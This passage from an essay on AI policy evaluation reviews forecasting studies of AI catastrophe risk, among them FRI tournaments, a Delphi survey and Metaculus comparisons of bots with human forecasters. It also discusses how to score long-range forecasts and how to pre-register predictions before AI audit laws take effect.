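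Forecasters could instead give separate answers for the dangerous and the calm world, but that works only if someone has thought of every important factor that affects both the vote and the risk. They could also imagine that an outside power imposes the law, whatever the circumstances. Their answer would then be a direct estimate of the law's effect, but no future event could show whether it was right.

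### What forecasters have said about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another over four months, according to Hadshar and FRI. The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1% and the experts put it at 6%, and the two groups disagreed most about AI, according to FRI's July 2023 announcement.

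For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Discussion did not move either group substantially towards the other. The two groups could agree that a rule would halve the risk and still disagree about whether to adopt it, because halving would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points on the concerned group's estimate and by 0.06 on the sceptics'.

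Later studies asked about policies more directly. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. So the experts expected the measures to remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. They judged the measures as a package, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the AI companies' safeguards and how much from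 DNA screening.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause catastrophic harm within five years, first under business as usual and then under "pragmatic mitigations". Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably severe damage to something like democracy.

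| Source of risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These effects are large, but it is hard to say what would produce them. The study defined pragmatic mitigations only as practical, cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations to address AI risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid anchoring experts on arbitrary figures, and they accept that the experts may have imagined different policies. The definition also comes close to assuming success, because a measure that did not reduce risk would hardly be cost-effective. The answers are better evidence that experts think the risks can be reduced than that any actual law reduces them.

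The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also runs a standing panel, which had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy when it was introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's survey of May and June 2026, which asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. In 2022, superforecasters were much less worried than experts about extinction, but in the 2026 survey they were not less worried about a disaster of this size.

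A 62% risk spread evenly over the period comes to about 4% a year. That is one of the few expert figures for something near California's threshold for a catastrophe. The forecasters were predicting the actual future, with whatever laws they expected governments to pass, so the figure is not a base rate without regulation. If they thought those laws would halve the risk, the rate without them would be about 8%.

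Experts in the same survey estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The difference does not measure what a government would gain by slowing AI down, because progress might be slow due to a war or an early accident, which would change the risk in other ways too.

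### Good records on short questions

How far to trust such numbers depends partly on the forecasters' record, and people no longer have a clear lead over machines. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20.03 points a question. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, they trailed by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. By summer the gap was 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), though four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July using its own benchmark, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

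Metaculus's questions resolve within months. Typical ones in the spring were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Forecasters get quick feedback on such questions, and giving the status quo extra weight makes their forecasts more accurate. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters do this. Nobody knows whether it also helps with forecasts that span fifty years of rapid change.

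Probabilities near zero are also very hard to score. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. Their forecasts imply a tenfold difference in the value of preventing each disaster. If 100 of these questions resolve without a disaster, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only (0.999/0.99)^100, or about 2.5 to one. Reaching ten to one takes about 250 such questions. A single question provides very little evidence. If the world gets to 2100 without an AI catastrophe, that will favour the sceptics' 0.12% over the concerned group's 20% by just 0.9988/0.8, or 1.25 to one.

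In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall in their 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Their short-term records therefore give little reason to prefer one group's estimate of extinction risk. It is still unclear whether forecasters who are more accurate over a few years are also more accurate over longer periods. FRI hopes to study this as the forecasts for 2030 resolve.

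Expertise in a subject does not guarantee good forecasts about AI either. Most participants in the 2025 biology study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched one by April 2025. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that forecasting benchmarks have not yet covered the specialised technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

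The direction of such errors affects how effective an intervention appears. Nuclear forecasters expected too much, so a treaty judged against their predictions looks more effective than it was. These AI forecasters expected too little, so a rule that helped could look useless or even harmful when judged against their predictions.

### Scoring answers that nobody can check

Some methods try to reward careful forecasts without waiting for the outcome. In *reciprocal scoring*, which the economist Ezra Karger and three colleagues proposed in 2021, each forecaster also predicts the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters and earns more for coming closer. If the members of that group are trying to get the right answer, a forecaster can best predict their median by trying to get it too. On questions that did resolve, Karger and colleagues found that this method produced about the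 same accuracy as paying people for being right. They also had two teams estimate how many Covid deaths various policies would prevent, a causal question that no outcome could settle, and the teams gave similar answers.

That is encouraging, but two teams can agree and both be wrong. In the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. They may have been better judges of risk, or they may just have held more typical views, which makes other people easier to predict.

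Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, would have failed on nuclear proliferation. In *Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) argues that American experts and policymakers shared a "proliferation paradigm", a picture of the nuclear past and future that limited what they could imagine. Experts who share such a picture can predict one another very well and all be wrong. The method removes careless errors but not shared ones, and forecasters who have all read the same few papers on AI risk probably have many errors in common.

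Another approach is to identify early events that should change a long-term estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and says it would rise to 20% if AI agents caused a major blackout by 2030, which has a 30% chance. To be consistent, the forecaster must lower the estimate to about 5.7% if no such blackout occurs, because 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5.7% ≈ 10%. In 2030 anyone can check the blackout forecast and whether the forecaster revised the estimate, but this cannot show that 20% was the right figure after a blackout. FRI's 2024 study of "conditional trees" used a similar method to find questions about AI risk, and reported that they were more informative than those on existing platforms.

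### What to write down before a rule starts

Forecasts are most useful to an evaluator when people make them for that purpose. Before a rule takes effect, its supporters and critics can each record what they expect to see if it works and if it does not, with a date for each prediction. The table illustrates this for a rule requiring outside audits from January 2028, as in Illinois. "Works" means the audits halve the 2% annual risk, as in the running example. The probabilities are invented.

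| Prediction | Date | If it works | If it does not | Likelihood ratio if true | Likelihood ratio if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer delays or changes a release because of an audit | End of 2028 | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| A second team contradicts fewer than 5% of the auditors' passes | End of 2029 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Audits catch at least half of staged safeguard failures | End of 2030 | 50% | 25% | 2.0 | 0.67 |
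| No catastrophe has occurred | End of 2037 | 90% | 82% | 1.1 | 0.52 |

The probabilities for a rule that does not work should be well above zero, because audits could change how developers behave without making a catastrophe less likely. If the first three predictions came true and were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to six, raising someone's confidence that the rule works from 50% to 86% by the end of 2030. They are probably not independent, since one conscientious audit firm could bring about all three, so 86% is an upper limit. Even so, an evaluator would learn more from them than from the quiet decade in the last row.

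The wording of a forecast question has to be exact. FRI's 2026 survey asked when the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because both models had already been released. Without a written criterion, people on both sides could have claimed that the event supported their forecast.

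The record should also include who will judge each prediction, what data they will use, and which other laws the forecasters assume will be in force. Somebody independent should hold the record so that nobody can revise it later. New York's duties for developers begin in January 2027, which leaves less than a month to do this there, but there is still a year for the Illinois audits.
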